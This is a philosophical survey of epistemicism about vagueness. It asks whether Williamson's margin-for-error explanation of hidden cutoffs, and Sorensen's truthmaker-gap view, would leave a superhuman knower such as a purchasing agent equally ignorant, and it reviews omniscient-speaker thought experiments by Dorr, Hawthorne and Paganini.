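Wright's most important objection, for this purpose, concerns a row of canes that range from under 5 feet 6 inches to over 6 feet 6 inches in steps of a sixteenth of an inch. Someone who judges by eye cannot tell which is the last cane under six feet, and a margin for error explains why. But that person can find it with a tape measure. Wright concludes that Williamson has at most explained why nobody can find a vague word's cutoff by the methods people ordinarily use to apply the word, not why nobody could find it at all.

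The two cases obviously differ. Anyone who understands "less than six feet long" knows which property it stands for, and so knows that a tape measure is the right instrument, but nobody knows exactly which property "large purchase" stands for. Wright anticipates this reply and asks why nobody could find that out. Williamson's answer concerns only what native speakers can tell apart. So if we accept the comparison with the canes, the explanation gives no reason to think a different kind of knower would fail.

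Wright also asks why people cannot even justify a belief about the cutoff. A margin for error limits knowledge because what someone knows must be true, but a justified belief can be false, so it cannot have a margin in the same sense. Although Williamson makes several further suggestions about justification, Wright thinks it is enough that, by our ordinary standards, neighbouring cases in a sorites series do not differ significantly. It would be absurd, for example, to claim to be justified in calling one patch red and another orange when they look exactly alike. However, these are human standards, and the margin-for-error principle would not prevent a better-informed agent from having a well-supported opinion about the cutoff that fell short of knowledge.

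### "Roughly six feet tall"

Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, ignorance, and margins for error*, argue that some forms of vagueness do not fit Williamson's model of inexact knowledge. Wright's own example of something epistemicists cannot explain is deliberate vagueness. Someone says that Jones is "roughly six feet tall" to avoid committing herself to an exact figure. On Wright's reconstruction, if epistemicism is correct, she has still made an exact claim, that Jones's height lies within a range whose limits she does not know. The range begins somewhere between, say, 5 feet 10 and 5 feet 11½, and ends somewhere between 6 feet ½ inch and 6 feet 2.

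The same must be true of the intention behind her words. If she wants someone to stand "roughly here", her intention has exact limits before she speaks, and she cannot know what they are. Epistemicists can point out that people often have intentions whose exact content they do not know. For example, a person can intend to drink water without knowing what water is. Wright replies that people who use "water" mean to leave room for an account of what water is, and have some idea how to look for one. Nobody who says "roughly here" means to leave room for a discovery about where that area ends. An epistemicist can answer that use fixes meaning whether or not speakers want it to. But this does not answer Wright's main complaint that epistemicists cannot say how use fixes these particular limits.

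In a footnote, Wright discusses Williamson's example of a word deliberately left unfinished. Someone introduces "dommal" with only two rules: it applies to all dogs, and it does not apply to non-mammals. Most people would say that nobody has decided whether cats are dommals, but Williamson thinks that cats are not dommals. Wright compares this with a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and to exclude anyone without a PhD, and then adjourns. It would be strange to conclude that Dr Smith, who has a PhD, will not be shortlisted.

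The epistemicist can reply that the committee has not yet decided, whereas "dommal" already has whatever meaning the rules gave it. The designer's instruction resembles "dommal" in that the agent has to act on words she has already used, but it resembles the committee example in that she has never made up her mind about the $500 chair. If Wright is correct about cases like hers, her intention has no hidden boundary there, and a superhuman knower would find only that she had not decided.

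### What would "definitely" mean?

If borderline cases are those in which a certain obstacle prevents knowledge, epistemicists should be able to define "definitely" in terms of that obstacle. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* does so by requiring truth on every interpretation that could easily have been correct without our noticing. Caie, in *Vagueness and semantic indiscriminability* (2012), asks which situation those interpretations are supposed to describe. As Yli-Vakkuri reports the argument, there are two natural answers. Let *a* be the actual case, and let *b* be any case in which people use words slightly differently without noticing a difference in meaning:

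- Otherworldly: *s* is definitely true in *a* if, in every such *b*, what *s* expresses in *b* is true in *b*.
- Actualistic: *s* is definitely true in *a* if, in every such *b*, what *s* expresses in *b* is true in *a*.

The otherworldly definition makes some precise sentences borderline. Suppose the sentence "Exactly 512 of the thousand shoppers named a figure of $500 or less" is true, which anyone could establish by counting. If one of those 512 had named a figure above $500, the sentence would have been false without any change in its meaning. On this definition, it is therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false.

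The actualistic definition avoids that result, because what the sentence expresses in the similar case is still true of the actual shoppers. But it fails for sentences that link words to their meanings, such as "'A $500 purchase is large' is true if and only if a $500 purchase is large". People whose cutoff is $501 know that this sentence is true, as we do. Our use is one of the cases similar to theirs, so on this definition the sentence is definitely true for them only if what *we* mean by it is true of their situation. What we mean is false of their situation, because a $500 purchase is large in our sense but their sentence "A $500 purchase is large" is false. The definition therefore implies that something they plainly know is not definitely true for them, which an epistemicist cannot accept.

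Yli-Vakkuri gives another example, "The Standard Meter is one meter long", a sentence about the platinum bar whose length fixed the meaning of "meter". If the bar had been slightly longer, the sentence would have expressed a proposition that is actually false. The sentence is therefore borderline on the actualistic definition, even though people know that it is true.

Caie concludes that our inability to tell our own situation from similar ones cannot adequately explain what a borderline case is. Yli-Vakkuri does not find all of Caie's arguments decisive, but he agrees that both definitions fail. He also relies on Peter Fritz's result that, given some natural conditions on "definitely", no definition can succeed if it uses only the situation in which people utter a sentence and the situation it describes.

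His solution is to add a third element, a hypothesis about how meaning depends on use. In the designer's case, we keep everyone's use of "large purchase" fixed and vary the rule. If the rule is the median, the cutoff is $500. For all she can know, the rule might be some other function of the answers that puts the cutoff at $530. "A $500 purchase is large" is borderline because it is true on one hypothesis and false on the other. The troublesome sentences about truth and the Standard Meter are definite because people know enough about the rule to exclude any hypothesis that would make them false.

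This moves the ignorance from how words might have been used to how meaning depends on their actual use. Yli-Vakkuri says he has no explanation of why people cannot know the rule, and that it is unclear what semantic plasticity is still needed for. Domosławski (2022) defends plasticity, which he considers essential to Williamson's theory. He starts from the fact that large changes in use change meaning. We can divide any large change into small ones, so it is natural to conjecture that small changes shift meaning slightly. But the division guarantees only that *some* small changes do so. If a change in use moved the cutoff from $500 to $5,000 in a thousand steps, at least one step moved it by $4.50 or more, but many others might not have moved it at all.

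Yli-Vakkuri also argues directly that shifts in meaning cannot explain every case of ignorance. Take a complete and precise description of how people use "large purchase", and consider the sentence "If people use the words in this way, a $500 purchase is large". "If" has its simple logical meaning here, so the sentence is true whenever its first half is false. The sentence is true but, he argues, borderline. Yet nobody could easily have accepted it and been wrong. If people had used the words differently, the first half would have been false and the whole sentence therefore true. If they had used them in the same way, the words would have had the same meaning, so the sentence would still have been true.

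Williamson concedes that such sentences refute the simplest way of linking borderline cases to semantic plasticity, but he replies that plasticity can still explain them indirectly. Since the description of use is definitely true, the whole sentence is borderline exactly when "A $500 purchase is large" is borderline, and plasticity explains why the latter is. He also thinks that a definition of "definitely" need not explain the source of vagueness, just as an account of what the word "light" means need not include a theory of light.

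Both sides assume Distribution, the principle that if *p* is definite and "if *p*, then *q*" is definite, then *q* is definite. Magidor argues in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that epistemicists should reject it. Her example uses "tall", but "large purchase" works too. She would count "'Large purchase' refers to purchases of $500 or more" as definite, because it mentions the vague words without using them. It is also definite that if the words refer to those purchases, then a purchase is large if and only if it costs at least $500. But "A purchase is large if and only if it costs at least $500" is borderline, and so not definite. Williamson denies that the sentence about reference is definite, because "refers" could also easily have had a slightly different meaning.

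Magidor accepts that nobody knows the sentence about reference. If that sentence is definite, something other than vagueness must explain why people don't know it. The obvious candidate is that the words could easily have referred to purchases of $501 or more, just as the tree could easily have had one more leaf. Better observation helps people count leaves, and on this view nothing yet rules out that it could also help them learn what words refer to. If Yli-Vakkuri is right instead, a complete record of use would not be enough, because the knower would also need the rule. He describes borderline cases as those with an obstacle to "us (and to creatures relevantly like us)", which leaves open whether a superhuman knower is relevantly like us.

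### Uncertainty about one's own uncertainty

A recent proposal bases the explanation on people's imperfect grasp of their own judgements. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines higher-order uncertainty as uncertainty about what opinions you should have. For example, the designer might be 60 per cent confident that a $500 purchase is large, but still wonder whether 45 or 75 per cent would fit her evidence better. In a talk at that year's Australasian philosophy conference, Dai (2026) followed Dorst's later work in using this kind of uncertainty to explain vagueness.

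Dai argues that people's inability to tell neighbouring cases apart cannot by itself explain vagueness, because such an explanation undermines itself. The coloured patches suggest one way this could happen. If a viewer responded to each patch exactly as she responded to the next, she would give the same verdict on every patch. Since she calls one end red and the other orange, she must respond differently to two neighbours somewhere in the row. Dai also objects that the margin-for-error principle relies on an assumption of gradualness, and he considers this assumption unnatural and incompatible with empirical data. He draws on psychological studies of discrimination and metacognition (people's awareness of their own thinking) and argues that higher-order uncertainty better explains the patterns that are not gradual.

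A better knower would probably have less of this uncertainty, at least where it could check its own record. An agent that stored all its judgements could find out how often it was right when it was 60 per cent confident. De Florio and Fano make a similar point about science in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*. Williamson's argument against the KK principle relies on a buffer zone, in which something is false but nobody is in a position to know that it is. They hold that the argument fails in science, where researchers measure their experimental error and so control the size of the zone.

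But a knower needs correct answers to compare with its own before it can measure its error. The purchasing agent can predict what shoppers will call large and then ask them. It can't check in the same way whether a $500 purchase *is* large, because the shoppers themselves are unsure and, according to epistemicists, may be wrong. So the agent could become very accurate about what people say and still be uncertain how far to trust its opinion about the cutoff. We can't learn from the psychological studies whether that uncertainty would ever disappear, since they concern human judgement.

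### If the explanation fails

Even if Williamson's explanation fails, the argument for cutoffs still stands, because it relies on logic and not on margins for error. But the epistemicist would then have no explanation for why nobody can find the cutoff.

Another explanation of why the boundaries are hidden, which originated with Sorensen, is that no fact in the world makes a borderline truth true. If so, even a complete investigation of the facts would presumably not reveal whether a $500 purchase was large, and a superhuman knower would be no better placed than the designer. But Jago (2013) argues in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism* that this view is incompatible with higher-order vagueness, the vagueness of where borderline cases begin and end, which he thinks very likely exists.

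Without a successful explanation of why people fail to find cutoffs, we could not conclude whether the purchasing agent would be able to find one. Wright's canes show that a better method sometimes overcomes a margin for error, but nobody has described a method that would do so for "large". And we would need to know why people fail before we could say whether a very different knower would face the same obstacle.

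## Does the argument apply only to human speakers, or to any knower?

Suppose that Williamson's explanation survives these objections and is right about why people cannot find the cutoff. To say that nobody can know the cutoff could still mean three different things:

1. No human speaker can know where the cutoff is.
2. No knower with finite powers of discrimination can know exactly where it is.
3. No knower whatever can know where it is.

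The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first because people have finite powers of discrimination. The reverse implications do not hold. A superhuman purchasing agent would not be a human speaker, so the first claim leaves open whether it could find the cutoff for "large purchase". If the second claim is true, the agent could not find the exact figure, though it might come very close. Only the third claim implies that even an ideal knower could not find it.

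Only one of the explanation's three premises, insensitivity, is about a particular kind of knower. Safety applies to a machine as much as to a person, however clever the machine is. The argument therefore establishes ignorance only for knowers whose beliefs stay the same when the cutoff moves slightly. To reach the third claim, an epistemicist would have to show that every possible knower is insensitive in this way, which does not follow from the margin-for-error principle.

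### Unknowable by whom?

Epistemicists' writings mostly fit the first claim. Williamson explains our ignorance in borderline cases by differences of meaning that native speakers cannot detect, although in the previous sentence he calls it "unavoidable ignorance", which sounds general. Yli-Vakkuri likewise speaks of an obstacle to "creatures relevantly like us" and calls the neighbouring meanings indiscriminable "to creatures like us".

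Weatherson (2003), in a review of Roy Sorensen's book *Vagueness and Contradiction*, points out that whatever is indiscriminable is indiscriminable *by* something. On Williamson's account, then, whether a case is definite depends on who is doing the discriminating, so a $500 purchase could be borderline for the designer but clear for her agent. Beall, in another review of the book, also takes Williamson to be explaining only relative borderline cases, where the ignorance is relative to a system of cognition, such as the human one.

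Other writers put the epistemicist's claim more strongly. Vecsey (2012), in *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases*, attributes to Williamson the "in-principle unknowability" of the boundaries and calls our ignorance irremediable. Łukowski (2008), a hostile critic who thinks the theory rests on fallacies, says in *Either Epistemicism or Logic* that its fundamental thesis is that we do not know the boundary and, for a reason of principle, never will. Yet both trace the ignorance to human limits. Vecsey mentions "our conceptual limitations" and people with "normal human abilities", and Łukowski says that epistemicists blame our imperfect minds. A limit can be permanent for humans without applying to every knower, just as people can never hear a bat's highest calls with their own ears, although bats can.

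Vecsey makes one claim that goes beyond human limits, which is that we would hardly be better off even if we knew all the relevant facts about baldness and all the semantic facts about "bald". This is hard to accept if epistemicism is true, because the cutoff is then one of the semantic facts. Someone who knows how much hair Jack has, and knows that "bald" applies to men with that much hair, can work out that "Jack is bald" is true. Vecsey's larger aim is to show that judgements about borderline cases cannot even be true. He argues that there is little point in calling a judgement true if no competent agent could establish its status, even in principle. But this argument assumes that no possible agent could do so, which is what he needs to show.

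### A knower with finer resolution

How much a better knower could learn depends on the smallest change in a cutoff that it would reliably detect, which we can call its resolution. The model that follows is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any knower's resolution for any vague word.

Suppose that the cutoff for "large purchase" is $500.00, that prices and cutoffs come in whole cents, and that small changes in use could easily have put the cutoff anywhere within $50 of where it is. Suppose also that the knower makes no mistakes about the cutoff except those that come from its limited resolution. A knower with resolution *r* may miss any shift smaller than *r*. So if the cutoff is *c*, the knower cannot rule out another possible cutoff *c′* when

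|*c′* − *c*| < *r*.

| Resolution | Cutoffs the knower cannot rule out | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $450.01 to $549.99 | 9,999 |
| $5 | $495.01 to $504.99 | 999 |
| $1 | $499.01 to $500.99 | 199 |
| Half a cent | $500.00 | 1 |

A knower with a resolution of $50 can place the $500 cutoff within about $50. It knows that a $600 purchase is large, but it doesn't know whether a $520 purchase is. With a resolution of $5, it also knows that the $520 purchase is large. With a resolution of half a cent, it can place the cutoff exactly, because the nearest alternatives, $499.99 and $500.01, are each a cent away and it would detect a shift to either. There is then no similar case in which it wrongly believes that the cutoff is $500.00, so the margin-for-error argument gives no reason to deny that it knows the cutoff.

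In this model the second claim is false, because a finite resolution is enough if it is finer than the gaps between the possible cutoffs. The claim is more plausible for words such as "tall". Height varies continuously, so the cutoff could lie at any point in a range, and a knower with finite resolution could only narrow it down to a small interval. Such an interval would not matter for the purchasing agent, which could still classify every order correctly if it knew only that the cutoff was above $499.99 and no higher than $500.00.

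A knower with a resolution of half a cent could also solve the sorites paradox by saying which step of the argument is false. The designer never knows that an amount is not large when the amount one cent higher is large, but this knower knows that a $499.99 purchase is not large, even though a $500 purchase is.

Fine resolution is not sufficient for knowledge, though. An agent could believe the cutoff is $530 when it is $500, $531 when it is $501, and so on. It would register every shift and always be wrong. To know the cutoff, a knower needs a belief that is correct and that moves when the cutoff moves. The model also leaves open whether any knower could have such fine resolution. That depends on what a knower could learn from data about usage.

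### Creatures built to be right

Williamson considers creatures that might know what we cannot. He does so at the end of his answer to Yli-Vakkuri's sentence "If people use the words in this way, a $500 purchase is large", where "in this way" stands for a complete and precise description of how people actually use "large purchase". No small shift in use could make this sentence express a falsehood, so Williamson needs another explanation for why nobody knows it is true.

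His explanation is based on how someone would come to believe it. Suppose that use had been slightly different and the cutoff had been $501. The believer could then easily have accepted, in much the same way, a similar sentence with a description of that other pattern of use. The description would have been correct, but "A $500 purchase is large" would have expressed a falsehood, so the whole sentence would have been false. Since the believer's method could easily have led to a mistake, just as irrational plumping can in mathematics, the actual belief is not knowledge.

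Williamson then describes an exception, imagining creatures wired to believe the sentence about the actual pattern of use but never, in any close case, a similar sentence about a different pattern. Their method would not easily lead them into error. If we fill in the story suitably, he writes, their true beliefs "may bizarrely constitute knowledge". He then asks whether the creatures might infer that a $500 purchase is large if they also somehow knew that the massively detailed description was correct. In that case, he says, the purchase is presumably not a borderline case *for them*.

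Domosławski reports that Williamson accepts that there are cases of such bizarre knowledge, but Williamson is more guarded in the passage itself. He says that the creatures' beliefs *may* be knowledge, and he only asks whether this extends to knowledge of the borderline case.

He adds that the purchase may still be a borderline case for us. The creatures use "large" differently from us, even if they happen to express the same proposition with it, so a correct description of their use would be incorrect for ours. If we met and talked to them, it might be unclear to us whether their word meant the same as ours. So he does not concede that anyone could know the cutoff of *our* word.

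The creatures also lack a general ability to find cutoffs, because their wiring covers only one pattern of use. If use had been slightly different, they would have had no sentence connecting the new pattern to a cutoff, so they could not have worked out whether a $500 purchase was large. A trained machine's belief in such a sentence would not automatically be as safe as theirs. It would be unsafe if slightly different training could easily have made the machine equally confident of a false sentence of the same kind.

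Even so, the passage counts against the third claim as a reading of Williamson's theory. If safety and shifting meanings were enough to put the cutoff beyond every knower, these creatures would be as ignorant as we are. Domosławski considers a case closer to that of a superhuman agent, in which speakers could tell which utterances would shift what a word refers to. He thinks such speakers would seem to be in a position to know the word's boundary. He says Williamson's model relies on the claim that actual speakers cannot tell these utterances apart.

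### Sorensen's absolute borderline cases

Sorensen does defend the third claim. In *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), he holds that a word is vague only if it has absolute borderline cases. His article on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index and checks whether it exceeds 30. If that leaves the matter unclear, she can consult a chart of weights and heights, although the chart doesn't account for muscle or large bones. He may be a borderline case relative to the tests she has tried, but he is an absolute borderline case only if every possible test would fail to settle the question.

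Weatherson explains that Sorensen does not attribute the ignorance to limited powers of discrimination. If that were the cause, a more discerning observer, "say God", could know where the boundary is, but Sorensen denies that even God could know. He has two arguments for this.

The first concerns what it takes to be competent with a word. Sorensen holds that anyone who uses "large" competently must believe every statement like "If a $499 purchase is not large, then a $500 purchase is not large either". With the cutoff at $500, this statement is false, and he thinks it is analytically false, meaning that the meanings of the words make it false. So competence with the word requires a false belief, and that belief prevents the speaker from knowing the truth about the borderline case. Beall adds that Sorensen explains the belief partly by human psychology, since people tend to "round off insignificant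 differences".

That explanation doesn't obviously apply to God, or to a machine without the human habit of rounding off. Weatherson takes Sorensen's argument to be that believing all these statements gives us many true beliefs and only one false one. He replies that this is at best a reason for *us* to believe them. He also finds it very implausible, especially for an epistemicist, that God could not know more about our language than we do. Another drawback of the policy is that people who adopt it can no longer safely believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

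Sorensen's second argument concerns truthmakers, the things in the world that make statements true, as falling rain makes it true that it is raining. In Sorensen's example, as Weatherson describes it, both sides of a card read "The sentence on the other side of this card is false." If both sentences have truth values, one is true and the other false. But anything that could make one true could equally make the other true. Sorensen therefore concludes that the true one has no truthmaker.

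He suggests that truths about borderline cases are like this. A $500 purchase is large, but nothing makes it so. If a truth can be known only through what makes it true, no one could know this one. Jago reports that Sorensen calls such truths "epistemic islands", because nothing gives a knower access to them. Someone who believed one would have made a lucky guess.

Sorensen's encyclopedia entry gives a reason to look beyond use when explaining vagueness. Psycholinguists postulate an innate language of thought that people do not use to communicate. The entry treats this language as vague, but a community's speech habits can't explain why. If the designer's intention exists in such a language before she puts it into English, Williamson's explanation might cover her instruction but not the thought behind it.

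The second argument, if it works, does show that no knower could find the cutoff. On Jago's reconstruction, two possible worlds could agree on all the facts and still have the cutoff in different places. Perfect resolution would not help, because the worlds contain no difference that a knower could detect. A complete record of use would not help either, even combined with full knowledge of how use affects meaning. And a creature wired to believe that the cutoff was $500 would have the same belief in a factually identical world where it was $501.

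But this result creates a serious problem for an epistemicist. Williamson holds that use and the speakers' surroundings fix the cutoff. If so, something puts the cutoff at $500, and Sorensen's argument does not apply. If Sorensen is right, nothing selects $500 over $501, and the epistemicist has to accept what the critics found so hard to believe. As Jago presents the same choice, an epistemicist who rejects truths without truthmakers has to explain what makes one amount large and the next lower amount not large.

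Jago also argues that the view conflicts with higher-order vagueness. Sorensen accepts that it can be vague where the borderline cases of "large" begin. But according to Jago, if a statement has a truthmaker, Sorensen must hold that the truthmaker determinately exists, since it makes it true that it exists, and that it determinately makes the statement true. It follows that every determinate truth is determinately determinate, so it could never be vague where the borderline cases begin.

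Jago notes that Sorensen also allows some a priori truths (truths people can know without observation) to be knowable even though they lack truthmakers. This exception may extend to sharp boundaries. If the statement "If a $499 purchase is not large, then a $500 purchase is not large either" is analytically false, then "A $499 purchase is not large and a $500 purchase is" is analytically true. Sorensen would have to explain why no one could know this truth a priori when people know other truths that have no truthmaker.

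Weatherson doubts that Sorensen's view still counts as epistemicism, since vagueness would consist in missing truthmakers and the ignorance would be only a consequence. He also says Sorensen is open about how speculative the proposal is. Edgington (2010), in *Sorensen on vagueness and contradiction*, agrees with Sorensen that the main premise of the sorites is false, but rejects both his sharp boundaries and his explanation by truthmaker gaps. Of these arguments, only Sorensen's would make the cutoff unknowable to every knower, and it depends on giving up Williamson's account of how cutoffs come about.

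### Knowing about a word and knowing with it

There are two things that a superhuman knower might know about the cutoff:

- The English words "large purchase" apply to purchases of $500 or more.
- Large purchases are those that cost $500 or more.

The first is a fact about English, and a knower that had never used the word "large" could state it in Japanese or in a language of its own. The second is about purchases, and we express it with words whose meaning depends on how people use them. The first could have been false, because people could have spoken differently, but the second arguably could not have been false if the company's circumstances were the same.

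The two facts therefore need different parts of Williamson's explanation. An outsider who studies English observes human usage just as it would observe the leaves on the tree, so the ordinary margin-for-error principle applies to its belief in the first fact. When someone expresses the second fact in English, we need the version of the principle that keeps the sentence fixed.

In one sense the designer may already know the second fact. If being a large purchase just is costing $500 or more, some philosophers would say she knows it by knowing that purchases of $500 or more cost $500 or more. Williamson discusses a similar view, on which anyone who knows that furze is furze knows that furze is gorse. He finds this view more plausible for knowledge than for vagueness, because when we ask whether something is vague we usually care about the particular words. Even on this view, the designer cannot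 recognise the truth when someone states it using the words "large purchase".

A knower that knew which purchases the words "large purchase" apply to could usually infer which purchases are large. If the words apply to exactly those purchases that cost $500 or more, and they apply to all and only large purchases, then large purchases are those that cost $500 or more. If the cutoff had been $501, a knower with fine enough resolution would have known that instead and concluded that large purchases are those that cost $501 or more. So the inference does not introduce a new risk of error.

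It does assume that the knower means the same by "large purchase" as everyone else. Williamson's creatures show why this could fail. An agent that judged with complete confidence whether each amount was a "large purchase" would be using the words as no human speaker does. Its use might give them a slightly different meaning, with a cutoff at $480. The agent could then know that purchases of $480 or more are large in its own sense and still not know which purchases the designer's words cover, which it needs to know to follow her instruction.

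The word "apply" raises another difficulty. Williamson thinks "refers" could easily have had a slightly different meaning, and the same presumably goes for "apply". An outsider with a slightly different notion of what it is for a word to apply to something might find a boundary very near the cutoff instead of the cutoff itself.

Sorensen's argument from competence, by contrast, threatens only the second kind of knowledge. Weatherson thinks Sorensen's view most naturally implies that someone who does not believe all the sorites statements lacks the concept. A knower without the concept could not even believe that large purchases start at $500. But it could still find out which purchases the designer's words apply to, just as a zoologist can learn which alarm call a monkey gives for each predator without making the calls herself.

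## What do thought experiments about an omniscient speaker show?

Williamson's wired creatures know about only one pattern of use. Philosophers have also imagined omniscient speakers, and have used them in two ways. Some ask where an omniscient speaker would stop in a sorites series, hoping to learn whether there is a cutoff. Sennet instead imagines an omniscient speaker who keeps a cutoff fixed while everyone else goes on guessing, to test whether shifting meanings explain why ordinary speakers cannot find it.

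### Where would an omniscient speaker stop?

Suppose we ask the designer whether a $1,000,000 purchase is large, then whether a $999,999 purchase is, and so on down to $1. She says "yes" at first, then stops at some point. A colleague would stop at a different amount, and so might the designer if we asked her again tomorrow. Many rivals of epistemicism deny that this variation is a sign of ignorance. They hold that the rules of language give "large" no sharp boundary, so even someone who knew everything could not find one.

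Williamson challenges this claim in *Vagueness* (1994) by replacing the ordinary speakers with omniscient ones who cooperate and use any discretion they have conservatively. A rival might think that the rules of English permit either answer near the middle of the series, so these speakers say "yes" only when the rules require it. Williamson argues that they would all stop at the same amount. If he is right, the series contains a boundary, and an omniscient speaker knows where it is.

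Dorr sets out a simplified version of the argument. We tell two omniscient speakers to say "yes" if and only if a purchase of *n* dollars is large. If both obey, then:

- the first says "yes" if and only if *L*(*n*);
- the second says "yes" if and only if *L*(*n*);
- so the first says "yes" if and only if the second does.

The same holds for every amount, so they stop together.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that both speakers obey. Suppose that a rival theory is true and that nothing settles whether a $500 purchase is large. A speaker who clearly says "yes" at $500 has obeyed only if the purchase is large, and one who clearly stays silent has obeyed only if it is not. Whatever she does, nothing settles whether she obeyed. Dorr asks what a cooperative person should do with a command that she cannot definitely carry out, and he sees no reason to expect every omniscient speaker to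 react the same way. One might give her last "yes" at $520 and another at $480. A supervaluationist can even allow that only one of them obeyed perfectly, while denying that anything settles which one. The first speaker obeyed if we make "large" precise by putting the cutoff at $520, and the second did if we put it at $480.

Williamson could define "cooperative" so that a cooperative speaker acts only on the desire to say "yes" if and only if the purchase is large. An omniscient speaker with that desire could surely satisfy it, which restores the proof. Dorr replies that it would then be unsettled which of the original speakers were cooperative. We would know that the cooperative ones stop at the same point, but we couldn't pick them out. He adds that asking when it is *mandatory* to apply the word, as Williamson in effect does, makes no important difference, since a rival can say that "mandatory"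 has borderline cases too.

So the argument gives a rival little reason to accept a cutoff. The speakers can definitely obey at every step only if there is a definite stopping point, which the rival denies.

The thought experiment has a different use for someone who already accepts Williamson's epistemicism. An epistemicist can say that the cutoff is at $500 and that omniscient speakers all stop there because they know every truth. That description is hard to reconcile with the claim that no knower whatever could know the cutoff, so Sorensen, who denies that even God could know it, would have to reject the description. But these speakers know the cutoff by stipulation, so their example doesn't show how a purchasing agent that started out ignorant could come to know it.

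### A "yes" that fades away

Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks what a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker to do. The philosopher Elisa Paganini, who criticises his answer, reports that he starts from a definition of omniscience:

*x* is omniscient if and only if, for every *P*, *x* knows that *P* exactly when *x* believes that *P*, and *x* believes that *P* exactly when definitely *P*.

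An omniscient being therefore believes and knows everything that is definitely so and nothing else. If a $500 purchase is a borderline case of a large purchase, the being knows neither that the purchase is large nor that it isn't, but has not missed anything that is definitely so.

This definition suits a theory on which there is no hidden cutoff. It would be a strange definition for an epistemicist, who explains "definitely" partly by what human speakers fail to notice. With that meaning of "definitely", the definition would make God ignorant of the cutoff simply because people are.

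Hawthorne then works out what cooperation requires. God is not cooperative if he says "yes" when the purchase is not large, or if he fails to say "yes" when it is. So if God is cooperative, he says "yes" if and only if the purchase is large. Since God is omniscient and accepts this, Hawthorne concludes that it holds definitely:

definitely, God says "yes" if and only if the purchase is large.

On this view, God says a clear "yes" to the $300,000 machine. As the price falls, the way he says the word gradually changes, until the sound he makes is definitely not a "yes". There is no sharp point at which he stops saying "yes", because he has found no sharp boundary.

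Dorr's remark about speakers who mumble gives a reason to doubt that the fading answer would work. For Hawthorne's rule to be definitely true, "says 'yes'" and "large" must match however we make them precise. Having borderline cases at $500 in both is not enough to guarantee this. Some vague words are linked in such a way, by what philosophers call penumbral connections. For example, wherever we draw the line between red and orange, nothing is both. But no such link connects a mumbled sound to the size of a purchase. We could make the two terms precise so that the sound at $500 counts as a "yes" but a $500 purchase is not large. Hawthorne's rule is false on that combination, so it is not definitely true.

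### Could an omniscient speaker cooperate at all?

Paganini objects to Hawthorne's account of cooperation. Suppose a $500 purchase is definitely a borderline case of a large purchase. By Hawthorne's own definition, God then knows that it is borderline. If someone asks him whether the purchase is large, the most informative answer he can give is that it is a borderline case, which is definitely not a "yes", not even a faded one. Hawthorne's rule requires it to be definite that God says "yes" if and only if the purchase is large. Since God definitely does not say "yes", he follows the rule only if the purchase is definitely not large, which a borderline case isn't. God therefore breaks the rule by giving the most helpful answer available, so the rule can't be what cooperation requires.

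The natural repair is to let God give more kinds of answer. He says "yes" when a purchase is definitely large, "borderline" when it is definitely a borderline case, "unclear whether borderline" when that is definitely unclear, and so on without end. Paganini argues that no list of this kind could cover the whole series. If every amount definitely fell under one of the answers, then somewhere a purchase that definitely fell under one answer would stand next to a purchase that definitely did not. That would be a sharp boundary of the kind that supervaluationists deny. They must therefore allow that some purchase, perhaps one of about $560, does not definitely fall under any of the answers, so no definite truth settles which one God should give.

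God has no cooperative response to that purchase. Telling him to keep silent in such cases would not help, because an instruction needs a condition that definitely applies when he should follow it, and by hypothesis there is none. Paganini concludes that an omniscient being could not cooperate at all if supervaluationism were true, because cooperating over part of the series isn't cooperating over the whole of it. She counts this neither for nor against the theory. She thinks it means that philosophers cannot use an omniscient speaker to test the theory, and that its defenders should accept that something about vague words cannot be expressed.

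The conclusion would not persuade an epistemicist, who holds that a $560 purchase is large if the cutoff is $500, so God can say "yes". Hawthorne and Paganini disagree about what God could do, but both assume a theory with no cutoff for him to know. Williamson's speakers stop together only because he gives them something definite to obey. In each case, the prediction about the omniscient speaker depends on a prior view about the cutoff.

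### Declining to answer without being ignorant

All three philosophers try to infer what a speaker knows from the speaker's answers. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, casts doubt on this inference by arguing that people can have good reason to avoid both "yes" and "no" even when they know all there is to know.

He imagines two creatures that search a jungle separately for fruit trees and have only two signals, a hoot and a yelp. A hoot leads the hearer to expect more fruit and a yelp leads him to expect less, but neither signal is tied to an exact number. When one creature finds a tree, the other can see that she has found it but cannot see the fruit. If the tree has, say, 65 fruits, either sound would make the hearer less confident of the true number, so the finder stays silent even though she knows exactly how many fruits there are.

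In *Iterating Definiteness*, Dorr (2008) thinks that people treat borderline questions in much the same way. In his example, a woman can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full, and a man who cannot see it asks her whether it is "pretty full". "Yes" would make him think that the glass is fuller than it is, and "no" would make him think that it is emptier. She could helpfully answer "It's about two-thirds full" or "It's a borderline case". If he had asked whether the glass was at least 65 per cent full, she should have said "I don't know". But that answer would be misleading when he asks whether it is "pretty full", because he would conclude that she could not see the glass very well. Dorr describes "It's a borderline case" as a way of excusing the lack of a straightforward answer while still giving the questioner useful information.

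People also hesitate when they can't mislead anyone, such as in an examination where the examiner can see the glass too. Dorr hopes to explain this by the habits of ordinary conversation. On this explanation, the examiner expects the candidate to answer as if she were informing someone, and would judge her eyesight or her English by her answer.

An omniscient speaker might therefore decline to say whether a $500 purchase is large even if no fact about it were hidden from her, so her silence would not be evidence of ignorance. It would not be evidence that there is no cutoff either, as another of Dorr's examples helps to show. Someone sees a few drops of water in a glass, and a person who cannot see the glass asks her whether there is water in it. She knows the true answer is "yes", but a bare "yes" would make him expect much more water. Similarly, a speaker who knew that the cutoff for "large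 purchase" was exactly $500 could truthfully call the $500 chair a large purchase, but the hearer would imagine something more expensive.

Dorr uses the conventions of English to distinguish the two glasses. They permit "yes" in the case of the drops, but give "yes" and "no" the same status when the glass is two-thirds full. An epistemicist would deny that the answers are really alike in the second case, since one of them is true. We cannot decide between the two views by watching a speaker who declines to answer.

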